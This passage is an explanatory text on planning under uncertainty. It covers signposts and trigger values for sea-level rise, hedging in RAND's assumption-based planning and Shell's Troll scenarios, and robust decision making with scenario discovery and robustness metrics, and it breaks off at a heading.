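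They then applied two common methods of detection. One fits the curve at² + bt + c to the height data, where t is time and 2a is the acceleration. At individual gauges, the acceleration would become consistently distinguishable from zero in the 2020s if the sea was heading for a rise of 1.5 to 2 metres. If it was heading for 0.5 to 1 metre, this could take until the 2030s.

The other method looks for a rate of rise higher than any before 2010. Using 40-year periods, Haigh and colleagues found that such a rate would be detectable in the global record in the mid to late 2010s on the two higher paths, and in the late 2010s or early 2020s on the lower ones. At individual gauges, it would be detectable up to 25 years later on the higher paths and up to 60 years later on the lower ones. Detection took longer with shorter periods because natural swings dominate them. With ten-year periods, none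 of the 12 records was likely to show such a rate on the half-metre path before 2100.

These delays affect what planners can conclude when a signpost has not fired. Other researchers had doubted high projections because the observed acceleration was far below 0.1 millimetres per year squared. Haigh's team showed that acceleration would not pass this value until around 2030 to 2050, even on the two highest paths. In the earlier example, silence lowered the estimated chance of failure from 10 percent to 2.5 percent because the signpost caught 80 percent of failures. If it would have caught only 20 percent by now, silence lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 percent. Planners should therefore estimate when a signpost would fire, as well as whether it would.

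Better analysis can shorten the delay. Haigh and colleagues detected accelerations up to two decades earlier when they used gauge records that other researchers had adjusted to remove the effects of known climate variability. They did not intend their dates as forecasts. Their noise model left out swings longer than about 50 years, and their paths rose without abrupt changes.

Researchers have since reported an abrupt acceleration in global sea level rise. The Technical University of Munich's *Global sea level rise accelerates abruptly* describes an analysis of satellite data in which the rate rose within a year or two, from about 2.9 millimetres a year before 2011 to about 4.1 afterwards. A difference of 1.2 millimetres a year would be hard to detect with a single gauge. According to a review of land subsidence, *A Century (1906‐2024) of Groundwater and Land Subsidence Studies in Greater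 Houston*, the uncertainty in a gauge's trend is 3 to 5 millimetres a year after 20 years of data and about 2 after 30, and it takes around 60 years to fall below 1. The change in the satellite data may not last. The European Space Agency, whose climate programme ran the study, treats this as an open question in *Global sea level rise is not steady*.

Combining many gauges also helps. Chris Piecuch of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) analysed all 70 gauges around the contiguous United States that were still active and had more than 30 years of data. He found that the rate of sea level rise increased from about 1.7 millimetres a year in 1900 to about 4.3 in 2024 (WHOI, *New study finds rate of U.S. coastal sea level rise doubled*, 2025). This is strong evidence of an acceleration on that coast, but anyone who had waited for it before starting sea defences would have lost decades.

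Earlier local signals could also mislead. Researchers once reported a "hotspot" of accelerating sea-level rise on the Atlantic coast north of Cape Hatteras, after comparing the trend for 1970–1989 with that for 1990–2009. A later paper, *Acceleration of U.S. Southeast and Gulf coast sea-level rise*, pointed out that rates there had also been high in the 1940s and had not increased further in the 12 years after the first study's data ended. Satellite studies found that the high rates had moved south. A town that had used the hotspot as its trigger for action could have mistaken a natural swing for a lasting change.

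### Choosing a trigger value

When a signpost is a measurement, planners have to choose a trigger, the value at which a prepared action is due. A lower trigger gives earlier warning and misses fewer real changes, but it causes more false alarms. Planners can compare possible triggers before adopting one by working out how often each would fire under today's conditions and under conditions in which the plan no longer works.

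Suppose a town's sea wall is adequate as long as a disastrous flood has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, but not if the chance rises to 3 percent. The town could wait for one such flood and then rebuild. If the risk is still 1 percent, this rule has an 18 percent chance of causing a false alarm over 20 years. If the risk has tripled, there is a 54 percent chance that no such flood occurs in that time and the town does nothing.

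Smaller floods provide more data. Suppose the town also counts a lesser flood that now has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would also become three times as likely. If each year is independent of the others, 20 years of counting gives these results:

| Trigger: lesser floods in 20 years | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of a miss if the risk has tripled |
|---|---|---|
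| 3 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 13% | 11% |
| 5 | 4% | 24% |
| 6 | 1% | 42% |

The best trigger depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose the town thinks the risk is equally likely to have tripled or stayed the same. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, a trigger of three floods has the lowest expected cost. If the two cost the same, the best trigger is four floods, and if a false alarm costs twice as much as a miss, it is five. Residents may disagree about the trigger even if they accept every number in the table, because the taxpayers who would fund an unnecessary wall may not be the people whose houses would flood without it.

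The town may not have 20 years to count floods. If it counts for only ten years and sets the trigger at two floods, it has a 26 percent chance of a false alarm and a 15 percent chance of a miss, both higher than with a trigger of four floods over 20 years. If no trigger keeps both chances tolerably low within the time available, planners need a better indicator or a plan that does not rely on the warning.

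A steady indicator can miss an important change. Average sea level varies less than the number of floods, but it would not show the town that storms were becoming stronger. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues propose using models to evaluate possible signposts against a set of criteria. Planners can then find out, before spending years watching a signpost, whether it would detect the change they care about.

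### When people move the threshold

A trigger is of little use if people can reinterpret it after the data arrive. They may do this without changing the threshold, by choosing a different set of measurements or a different start date, which can largely determine the result. Haigh and colleagues found that New York's tide gauge showed a statistically significant acceleration in sea-level rise over its whole record from 1856, but not when the analysis started in 1880. Of their 12 records, only the one from Brest, which has a gap in the 1940s, showed a significant acceleration from 1930 onwards.

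The choice of gauges can have the same effect. In July 2025, a US Department of Energy report stated that American tide gauges showed no obvious acceleration. It relied on five gauges, and WHOI notes that some of them stand where the land is moving. At Grand Isle in Louisiana, the land is thought to have sunk particularly fast in the 1960s and 1970s, which would make the rise look fast in those decades and could hide a later acceleration. Gavin (2025), in *Time and Tide Gauges wait for no Voortman*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, adds that the report showed only four of the five records and that the missing one had a very clear acceleration. The post is angry, but readers can check this claim against the report.

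Gavin also criticises a paper that found a significant acceleration in only 4 percent of 243 gauges around the world. Analysts who test that many records usually demand stronger evidence from each, because at the usual 5 percent standard about 12 would pass by chance. Critics say the paper's correction for this assumed that the gauges were unrelated, although neighbouring gauges respond to the same ocean. If they are right, ignoring a shared cause helped to hide a real change here, whereas it made weak evidence look strong in the case of the two intelligence agencies.

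Planners can limit such disputes by writing down the data source, start date, method and trigger before the results come in. They should still be able to correct a faulty measurement, such as one from a gauge on sinking land. But they should record the reason and set the new rule before they see the next results, preferably with the agreement of someone a missed warning would harm.

### Who watches, and who acts?

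The people who write a plan are often not the best ones to watch its signposts. The Army's doctrine writers depended on assumptions about foreign technology, but intelligence or technology specialists were better placed to monitor it. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to identify suitable monitors and make sure the monitoring is feasible. They also warn against watching things that don't bear on the assumption. If the Army wants to know whether it might spend most of its time cleaning up environmental disasters, it needs to know that a nuclear accident is plausible, but it doesn't need to follow every sign a nuclear engineer would use to predict one.

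If another organisation watches for the sign, its staff may not know which plan the sign affects or whom to tell. Raso and colleagues write that adaptive policies, which change as conditions do, depend both on detecting change and on ensuring that people act when necessary. If a signpost detects 80 percent of failures but people act on only half of its warnings, the organisation responds to 40 percent of failures. A perfect signpost would raise that figure only to 50 percent, while a guaranteed response to the existing one would raise it to 80, so assigning someone to respond may help more than a better sensor.

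The assignment has to be specific. For the Army's long-range weapons, it could state which intelligence office looks for fielded countermeasures, how often that office reports, and which officer must decide what to do and within how many weeks. It could also reserve money for the first stage of the response, so that the officer does not use up the warning time asking for a budget.

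## When should a hedge be bought before the warning comes?

A signpost gives planners a chance to act before an assumption fails, but some preparations need more time than any warning is likely to give. Planners must therefore decide which actions to take now and which to leave until a signpost appears. They face this choice for both shaping actions, which influence whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it does.

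### Clearing a room for the picnic

Dewar and colleagues explain hedging with a picnic that rain might spoil. Before the guests arrive, the organisers can clear a space indoors for the table and chairs, choose people to carry things in, and put the barbecue under the eaves. RAND counts these early tasks as hedges. It does not count carrying the table indoors, which can wait until it starts to rain.

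Planners who try to shape events have to know which outcome they want. At the Army 21 workshop, each group first had to agree on whether its imagined world would be good or bad for the Army, which was not always easy. The group whose world had the United Nations as the main peacekeeper decided it preferred that world to the present one, so it looked for ways to bring it about. A hedge doesn't require this agreement, because it prepares for an outcome whether or not the planners want it.

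### Planning as if the assumption had failed

The organisers can look for shaping actions knowing only that rain would spoil the picnic. To find hedges, they have to imagine the rain falling and work out what they would wish they had done earlier. Dewar and colleagues call this replanning. During the exercise, planners treat a plausible failure as certain. Otherwise, someone can point out that rain is unlikely, and the group never considers where the table would go.

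RAND strongly recommends identifying hedges with a "world", a fictional future in which one vulnerable assumption has failed for a plausible reason. Planners describe the world, then decide on a response that suits it and that the organisation could actually carry out. The hedges are the parts of that response that the organisation must start today to keep the response possible.

In the Army 21 world with the strong United Nations, American dominance had slowly faded. The UN called on the US Navy and Air Force but used other countries' armies on land, so the US Army had a minor role abroad and a smaller budget. Participants in the three-day workshop redesigned the Army in three parts. A combat force of three to five divisions would fight overseas, a large reserve force would handle domestic assistance and training, and some of the active troops would train the National Guard and Reserves.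 Officers would rotate among the three. The participants then worked out what the Army would have to do to reach this structure.

Planners need to describe the imagined world in only enough detail to make the failure vivid. If they want to restore the power of American long-range weapons, they need to know how the enemy defeated those weapons. If they want to change how soldiers fight, they can describe what the Army can no longer do without explaining the engineering.

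Dewar and colleagues admit that their reasons for using worlds come more from experience than from logic, and that a few senior leaders could analyse a failed assumption without one. Worlds also take so much work that hedging is the most laborious of the five steps. Drawing on business experience, the 1993 report suggests that more than six worlds become unwieldy and that fewer than three show a lack of creativity. The oil company Shell came to prefer fewer. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, the company began with six or seven scenarios at a time and had cut this to about three by the mid-1970s. Managers were then tempted to treat the middle one as the forecast, and from 1989 Shell usually wrote two.

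### Will the warning be long enough?

Replanning usually produces more actions than an organisation can take at once. To sort them, RAND's planners ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well they could see the failure coming, and how long the action would take to work. They use the answers in a short decision tree, which works for both shaping and hedging actions.

| Will there be a warning? | Next question | If yes | If no |
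|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Will it come early enough to complete the action? | Wait for the signpost | Consider acting now |
| No | Could the action still help if it began after the failure? | Wait for the failure | Consider acting now |

Rain may come to the picnic without warning, but two people can carry a table indoors in a minute, so the table can stay outside until it rains. A barbecue is much harder to move once lit, so it should start under the eaves. An army that learns only when a war begins that its weapons don't work has no quick remedy. Dewar and colleagues thought the possibility of such a surprise justified some immediate hedging.

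The 1993 report also sets a hedge's start date by counting back from the earliest date at which the assumption could plausibly fail. If that date is 2000 and the hedge takes five years, the organisation should put money for it in its 1995 budget and start then, even if no signpost has fired. In another of the report's examples, an eight-year hedge for an assumption that is safe for 25 years can wait 17 years, but a 20-year hedge for an assumption that is safe for only 20 has to start today. A distant problem can also need action before a nearer one if its hedge takes long enough. Budget rules lengthen the lead time. The Army's planners could not affect the budget for the next two years, so even an urgent action had to wait that long for money.

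The tree has two weaknesses. It puts an action on the "now" list whenever the warning would be too short, even if the action would finish only slightly late. A year of exposure may cost less than paying for a countermeasure many years early. The tree also leaves out the cost of the action and the chance that the assumption will fail. Dewar and colleagues say only that planners should "consider" acting now, and leave the final choice to the organisation's leaders, who need some way to make it.

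### What is waiting worth?

Suppose an assumption has a 10 percent chance of failing. A failure would cost the organisation $100 million if it is unprepared but $40 million if it has a hedge, and the hedge costs $3 million. The signpost has the same error rates as in the earlier example, so it gives a warning in time to buy the hedge in 80 percent of failures and a false alarm in 15 percent of cases where the assumption holds.

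In 1,000 such cases, the assumption fails in 100. An organisation that never hedges loses 10,000. If it buys the hedge at the start, it spends 3,000 on hedges and loses 4,000 in the failures, for a total of 7,000. If it waits for the signpost, it buys the hedge 215 times, for 645. It then loses 3,200 in the 80 failures it was warned about and 2,000 in the 20 that came without warning, for a total of 5,845. Compared with never hedging, buying at the start therefore saves 3.0 per case and waiting saves about 4.2.

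The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let p be the chance of failure, B the loss that the hedge prevents (here 60), and c its cost. Let d be the share of failures that bring a timely warning, and f the false alarm rate. The expected gains are:

Buy now: pB − c

Wait: pd(B − c) − (1 − p)fc

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better only if d, the share of failures in which a warning arrives in time and somebody acts on it, is above about 60 percent. A signpost that detects more failures than that may still not be good enough, because some warnings may come too late or be ignored. If leaders ignore half of all warnings, the gain from waiting falls from 4.2 to 2.1, and buying the hedge now is better.

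The formulas imply that planners should wait only if they would be content to go without the hedge when the signpost gives no warning. In this example, the chance of failure falls to about 2.5 percent when no warning comes. At that level the hedge would save 1.5 on average, less than its price of 3, so it makes sense to wait. The answer changes if the hedge is cheap, the danger is greater, or the price rises after the warning.

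| Change from the example | Gain from buying now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Hedge costs 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Hedge costs 8 | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| Chance of failure is 30% | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| Timely warning in only 40% of failures | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Hedge costs 3 now but 12 after a warning | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Planners will rarely know these numbers well, but rough estimates may be enough. If one expert thinks timely warnings would come in 70 percent of failures and another thinks 90 percent, both should still choose to wait. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of 60 percent, it is worth finding out who is right.

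These figures are averages, and some organisations also need to consider the worst case. Buying the hedge now limits the worst loss to 43, while waiting leaves a 2 percent chance of losing the full 100. An organisation that would not survive that loss might reasonably give up an average gain of 1.2 to avoid the risk.

Option value is the economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) points out that a company that invests gives up the chance to learn something that would have changed whether or when it invested. The article recommends combining scenarios with real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to make or extend an investment later. In the example, the option to wait is worth about 1.2 more than buying the hedge immediately. The difference would be 2.7 if the signpost caught every failure in time and never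 gave a false alarm.

A small payment now can sometimes preserve this option. Suppose the hedge takes so long to build that the warning would come early enough in only 40 percent of failures, but spending 0.5 of the 3 on designs and permits today would shorten the remaining work enough to raise that share to 80 percent. The expected gain from preparing this way would be about 3.8, compared with 3.0 for buying the whole hedge now and 1.9 for waiting without preparing. Many good hedges work like this, as when the picnic organisers clear a room so that they can decide later whether to use it.

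### Shell and the Troll gas field

The best-known business example of these ideas comes from Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s. Dewar and colleagues retell it from his 1991 book on strategic planning.

Shell was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to extract natural gas from the Troll field off Norway. One assumption behind the project was that gas prices would stay as high as they had been for the previous decade or so. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their gas and oil markets. If relations between the Soviet Union and NATO improved, those countries might drop the limit, cheap Soviet gas would arrive, and the platform might no longer pay for itself.

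Shell's planners therefore imagined a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and politics, opened up to the West and sold as much gas as it could. They thought Soviet leaders would need a justification like Lenin's New Economic Policy of the 1920s, which had relaxed state control for several years. So they looked for politicians and economists who might lead such a change. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser.

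According to this account, Shell had taken some actions simply because the scenario was plausible. It made an extra effort to reduce the cost of the Troll platform. It also avoided investing too much in new oil fields and refused to pay premium prices for other oil companies while its competitors were buying them for their reserves. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

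Shell's planners also questioned the assumption that oil prices, which had begun to swing wildly, would settle down. They imagined a future in which companies traded oil like any other commodity. A trading system for such a market usually takes years to design, so Shell began designing one before it knew whether it would need it. The system was running by the time the price collapsed.

These hedges would have cost Shell different amounts if the assumptions had held. A cheaper platform saves money whether gas prices rise or fall, so Shell had little reason to wait for a warning. The trading system had a long lead time, so it would have gone on the decision tree's "now" list. Not buying oil companies took no time and kept Shell's money available, but Shell would have missed the chance to buy reserves cheaply if prices had kept rising.

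Shell also began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price if the oil market collapsed. Dewar and colleagues call this a shaping action, though it would not have helped keep oil prices up. Which step of the method it belongs to depends on how the assumption is worded. It is a shaping action if the assumption is that Shell can sell its petrol at a good price, and a hedge if the assumption is that oil will stay expensive.

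### How far can the Shell story be trusted?

Schwartz was praising the work of a team he had led. Dewar and colleagues note that he gave no specific details of how Shell responded once Gorbachev's reforms began, and they presume that it did what its planners had worked out. Their dates are also loose, since they place the rush to buy oil companies in the late 1970s and say oil had by then been expensive "for nearly 10 years", although the price had jumped only in 1973.

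Shell did well partly for reasons outside the scenario. In 1993, Dewar and colleagues still wrote that the 35 percent limit looked likely to end. The gains in the story came from a collapse in the price of oil, not from a large increase in Soviet gas supplies. The hedges were useful because several different events could have made energy cheap, which is a good reason to prefer hedges that don't depend on one cause. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how well the planners had judged the Soviet Union.

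Other accounts match parts of the story. In a history celebrating 40 years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that they helped it anticipate the decline and collapse of the Soviet Union. It adds that workshops had imagined new markets in Eastern Europe long before the Berlin Wall came down. But it also acknowledges that all major choices involve contributions from many people. On its website, Shell is more cautious still, calling its scenarios "one of many inputs" to strategy.

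Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team as well as current and former top executives, give more reason for doubt. They write that in the 1980s Shell's top management "largely ignored" the scenarios of global growth and shifts in power, and that the company came close to shutting down scenario planning at least three times. Schwartz could still be right, because teams across Shell also wrote scenarios for single projects or countries, and one of those could have influenced the Troll project. But an oil company has good reasons to want a cheaper platform anyway, and none of these accounts establishes that Shell would have built a more expensive one without the scenario.

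The evidence that scenarios help managers react is somewhat better. Vecchiato studied Shell's later business in Russia and found that its managers noticed and responded to changes in the energy market faster than other foreign companies did, although the scenarios had not predicted those changes. In 2009, Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia, and it remained the only one for almost a decade. This is a single company, and its rivals differed from it in other ways. If the finding is right, though, scenario planning can shorten the time between a warning and a decision even when the scenarios fail to predict what happens.

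### Hedges that make failure more likely

The calculation above assumes that buying a hedge doesn't affect the chance of failure. Dewar and colleagues give a counterexample. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand their ground and look fierce, which is a shaping action. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge, but it may provoke an attack.

In the earlier example, the hedge reduces the loss from 100 to 40 and costs 3. If buying it raises the chance of failure from 10 percent to 17.5 percent, the expected loss, including the cost of the hedge, is 10, the same as with no hedge. Any larger increase makes buying the hedge worse than not buying it. For instance, a government that openly prepares to fight without an ally should ask whether the ally will take this as a sign that the alliance is ending.

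RAND suggests developing such hedges in absolute secrecy, or waiting until signposts show that the shaping actions are failing. Secrecy is risky because fewer people can check the plan, and an ally who discovers a secret hedge may react worse than if it had been open. Waiting works only if a signpost appears in time, and the person facing the animal may not get one.

Shaping also changes what a hedge is worth. If a shaping action halves the chance of failure to 5 percent, buying the hedge now only breaks even. Planners should therefore estimate the chance of failure after shaping. They should also be careful not to trust their own shaping too much, because a team that is confident it can prevent a failure will see little need to prepare for one.

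Some shaping actions should wait as well. Dewar and colleagues give the example of opening diplomatic relations with Latvia to help break up the Soviet Union. Doing this before the Soviet empire had serious cracks might have backfired.

### Hedges that wear out

A hedge bought early may be useless by the time the organisation needs it. If the hedge in the example lasts five years and the plan runs for ten, the organisation has to buy it twice, at a total cost of 6. The hedge saves the same amount on average, so buying it before the warning no longer brings any gain.

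A hedge can also lose its value as technology changes. RAND's 2012 review describes a study of whether the Pentagon should pay to keep a second manufacturer available for the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft. Competition would have had to save 30 percent to pay for itself. A second manufacturer would also have been a hedge against trouble with the first, but technology was changing so fast that it wasn't clear the government would later want another company to build an old design. The researchers recommended a single winner for the near term. They suggested that the government consider funding a rival able to compete for the next major upgrade of the aircraft's mission equipment, which the government was more likely to want.

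Scenarios also go out of date. Wilkinson and Kupers write that people become attached to familiar scenarios and start to think within them, and that Shell now updates or discards its scenarios as needed. A hedge designed for an old scenario should get the same review, particularly if the organisation renews it every year without discussion.

### Paying for something nobody uses

Dewar calls insurance a classic hedging action, and most people accept that a year without a claim doesn't make their insurance a mistake. Organisations find this harder to accept. In the example, 90 percent of the hedges bought at the start are never used, so an official who makes a sensible purchase will probably look wasteful. Waiting for the signpost lowers the unused share, but only to about 63 percent. The official who pays for a hedge may also have left the job by the time a successor benefits from it.

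The 2012 review argues that hedging is worth more than the last improvements to a plan for the expected future, but gives several reasons why defence officials neglect it. Successful leaders often work down a list of priorities, and a hedge against something unlikely rarely gets near the top. The Defense Department also relies on consensus among representatives whose job is to protect their own offices' programmes, so few of them will volunteer money to prepare for a future in which those programmes matter less.

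Reserving money in the budget for the year when a hedge must start, as the 1993 report advises, makes the hedge harder to forget. But a later budget can cancel the reservation, and hedges that would seriously disrupt current work face more resistance. Dewar and colleagues accept that an organisation may need clear evidence of failure before it can carry out such hedges. These are often large reorganisations with long lead times, so by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to start.

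Splitting the hedge, and doing only a small part early, can avoid some of this. No army would divide itself into three parts because the United Nations might one day take over peacekeeping, but it could have a few officers work out how to make the change, and it could test the new training arrangements in one unit.

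## How does robust decision making test a plan against thousands of futures?

In assumption-based planning, people imagine a few futures, in each of which one assumption fails. Robust decision making uses a computer for much of this work, so analysts can also examine futures in which several assumptions fail at once. Planners working by hand mostly have to ignore these combinations.

The method is a cycle of five steps:

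1. Frame the decision, by agreeing on the uncertainties, the options, the model and the measures of success.
2. Run every plan through the model in many futures.
3. Find the conditions in which each plan fails.
4. Redesign the plans to do better in those conditions.
5. Compare the trade-offs between the plans, and return to an earlier step if someone suggests a new plan or a new danger.

Lempert calls this exchange between people and computers "deliberation with analysis", and people still make the choice. In a 2006 paper, he and three colleagues wrote that robust decision making "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs (quoted in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the method by Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022).

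### Taxes, subsidies and 1,611 futures

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the cycle with a study that David Robalino and Lempert published in 2000. Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise energy-efficient technology. They compared a tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together. Their model simulated many people with different preferences, whose energy decisions changed the economy, which affected later decisions. They judged each policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy for that future.

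Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration of about 280 parts per million. For others, the researchers had only a plausible range. For example, the elasticity that measures how strongly energy costs affect economic growth could be anywhere between 0 and 0.1.

A model with many uncertain inputs has too many possible futures to run. Twenty inputs, each with only a high and a low value, give more than a million combinations. Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 combinations to represent the full range. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, fixed the others at their average values, and compared the policies as those five varied.

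They found that a tax with subsidies can work better than a tax alone if people's preferences differ and either the new technologies become much more productive as their use grows or people learn about them by adopting them. Analysts finish this kind of analysis by searching the full range of inputs for counterexamples that the chosen futures may have missed.

This result shows the conditions under which subsidies would be worth adding, though it doesn't predict whether they will work. A government can then look for evidence on whether those conditions hold.

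### Describing 200 failures in one sentence

Suppose a company runs its plan through 1,000 futures and the plan misses its goal in 200 of them. Analysts would learn little from reading 200 lists of inputs, so they use scenario discovery, a computer search for the few conditions that best describe when a plan fails. They find that the plan tends to fail when demand grows by more than 3 percent a year and the main supplier is more than two years late. Both conditions hold in 150 of the runs, and the plan fails in 120 of those.

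Analysts judge this description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, here 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. Density is the share of runs meeting its conditions that end in failure, here 120 out of 150, or 80 percent. The other 850 runs contain the remaining 80 failures, a failure rate of about 9 percent.

Raising coverage usually lowers density, and raising density usually lowers coverage. If the analysts drop the condition about the supplier, the description might include 400 runs, 180 of them failures, which raises coverage to 90 percent but lowers density to 45 percent. Adding a third condition instead might narrow the description to 60 runs, 57 of them failures. Density would then be 95 percent, but the description would leave out more than 70 percent of the failures.

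The description also has to be simple enough for people to use. In slides published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), Lempert describes algorithms that give the user many descriptions, each with a different mix of coverage, density and interpretability. The user has to decide which mix is most helpful.

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a "box" that contains every run, with each side spanning the range of one uncertain input. It then trims from one side the thin slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the runs left in the box. Repeating this produces a series of smaller boxes with higher density and lower coverage.

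EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a software library, gives a real example that follows settings used by Ben Bryant and Lempert. Of 882 runs, 89 were of interest. The algorithm removed about a tenth of the remaining data at each step and arrived at a box of 45 runs. All 45 were among the 89 of interest, so density was 100 percent and coverage was 51 percent. But the box had six conditions, which is a lot for a planning team to remember or watch. Some could be there by chance, because the algorithm tries so many slices. Analysts can check for this by repeating the search on random subsets of the runs and keeping the conditions that reappear.

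These conditions also help with the other steps of planning. If a plan fails when demand grows by more than 3 percent and the supplier is late, it relies on the assumption that those two things won't happen together. This assumption is load-bearing, though perhaps nobody had written it down, and the company can now set signposts for demand and for the supplier's progress.

It can also redesign the plan. Suppose a contract with a second supplier would cut the failures in those 150 runs from 120 to 15. Total failures would fall from 200 to 95, and the analysts could search those 95 for a new pattern. They should rerun all 1,000 futures, though, because the extra contract might make the plan too expensive when demand is weak. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a text from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of a flood wall. A first round of analysis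 may suggest a wall design that nobody had considered, and new futures that better distinguish between the designs.

### What would you have to believe?

Once the weak plans have been improved or dropped, decision-makers compare the rest. Suppose three plans have these scores in three futures, where higher is better:

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Regret in each future | Largest regret |
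|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0, 50, 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 50 | 70, 0, 0 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 45 | 20, 15, 5 | 20 |

Plan C is never the best plan, but it always scores within 20 points of the best. It is the robust choice if the planners want to limit their largest regret.

A manager who expects the first future will still prefer plan A. To find out how confident she would need to be, let p be the probability of the first future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The expected scores are:

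Plan A: 100p + 25(1 − p)

Plan B: 30p + 70(1 − p)

Plan C: 80p + 60(1 − p)

Plan A beats plan C only if p is above about 64 percent, and plan B beats plan C only if p is below about 17 percent. The 64 percent figure holds even if the second and third futures are not equally likely, because plan A is 35 points behind plan C in both.

The planners can ask what someone would have to believe to choose each plan, without having to predict what will happen. If one manager gives the first future a 25 percent chance and another gives it 55 percent, both should still choose plan C. If their estimates are 55 and 75 percent, their disagreement affects which plan to choose, and they know which probability to investigate. In a similar analysis of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert found that combining a tax with subsidies was better when two probabilities were both moderate or large: the chance of high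 damage from climate change, and the chance that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

The same reasoning applies to the conditions found by scenario discovery. Suppose the contract with a second supplier costs $7 million and a failure costs $50 million. When demand is high and the main supplier is late, the contract reduces the failure rate from 80 to 10 percent, which saves $35 million on average. If the contract makes no difference in other futures, it is worth buying when those conditions are more than 20 percent likely.

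This last calculation assumes that the model's runs are all equally likely. Analysts usually choose runs to cover a wide range of conditions, not to match how likely those conditions are, so a plan that fails in 80 percent of runs does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of failing.

### Plans that change course

The plans above stay the same whatever happens, but analysts can also test adaptive plans. Suppose the planners start with plan C and switch to plan A if a signpost suggests that the first future is arriving. Switching late lowers plan A's scores by 10 points, to 90, 30 and 0.

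With a perfect signpost, this adaptive plan would score 90, 75 and 45, and its largest regret would be 15. But suppose the signpost detects the first future 80 percent of the time and gives false alarms in 15 percent of other cases, rates like those in the earlier examples. The average scores become about 88, 68 and 38, and the largest average regret rises to about 22, slightly worse than staying with plan C. The adaptive plan beats plan C on this measure only if the false alarm rate is below about 11 percent. Analysts should therefore simulate the signpost's errors along with the plan, or they will make adaptive plans look too good.

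Dynamic adaptive policy pathways is a related method for plans that could change course several times. Planners estimate each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop being good enough, and map which actions could come next. They can use scenario discovery to find these tipping points, according to Uncertain Futures' web guide *scenario discovery*.

For example, a town's existing sea wall might be adequate until the sea rises by 30 centimetres, and a higher wall until it rises by 80. After that, residents would have to move. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town needs the higher wall in 30 years, and if it rises half as fast, in 60. The town can put its actions in order without knowing which will happen. If the higher wall takes ten years to build, starting work at a trigger of 20 centimetres leaves enough time in both cases. A map of pathways can also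 show early choices that would close off later ones, such as allowing new houses on the only land where a higher wall could stand.

### Different measures, different winners

Largest regret is only one way to measure robustness. Other measures can give a different winner, even for the same three plans and futures:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 50 | 70 | 20 | C |
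| Worst score | 10 | 30 | 45 | C |
| Average score | 50 | 57 | 67 | C |
| Best score | 100 | 90 | 80 | A |
| Number of futures with a score of at least 85 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B |
| How far the worst score is below the plan's own median (lower is better) | 30 | 20 | 30 | B |

*Robustness Metrics*, a 2018 comparison by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, explains such disagreements by breaking each measure into three parts. A measure may use the raw scores, the regrets, or only whether a plan meets a standard. It may consider every future or only some, such as the worst. It then combines the results into one number, for instance by averaging them. Two measures are more likely to agree on which of two plans is more robust if the measures are similar in all three parts, or if one plan beats the other in nearly every future.

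They tested this on the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia (72 plans and 125 futures), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 plans and 28 futures), and flood protection on an imaginary Dutch river (11 plans and 3,000 futures). For each pair of measures, they counted how often both ranked two plans in the same order.

Many measures ranked the plans similarly. The average score and the largest regret put 89 to 100 percent of pairs of plans in the same order, depending on the case and the goal. The worst score and the largest regret agreed on only 46 percent of pairs in Adelaide, but on 89 to 98 percent elsewhere. Many of the Adelaide plans never met demand in their worst future, so the worst score could not distinguish between them.

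The sharpest disagreement involved a measure of how far a plan's poorer results fall below its own median. In tests of the same plans and futures at Lake Como, it agreed with the largest regret on 97 percent of pairs of plans when the goal was preventing floods, but on only 6 percent when the goal was supplying irrigation water. For irrigation, the two measures therefore ranked the plans in nearly opposite orders.

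Planners who call a plan "robust" should therefore say which measure they used. McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that fits the decision. A city that must not run out of water should count how often a plan meets demand. If building too much is also a concern, it can look at regret in terms of cost. The more serious a failure would be, the more weight the city should give to bad futures. Planners can also try several measures. If the same plan ranks first on every measure that seems reasonable, they don't need to settle which measure is best. If different plans rank first, they have to discuss how much risk they want to take.

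### Who chooses the futures?

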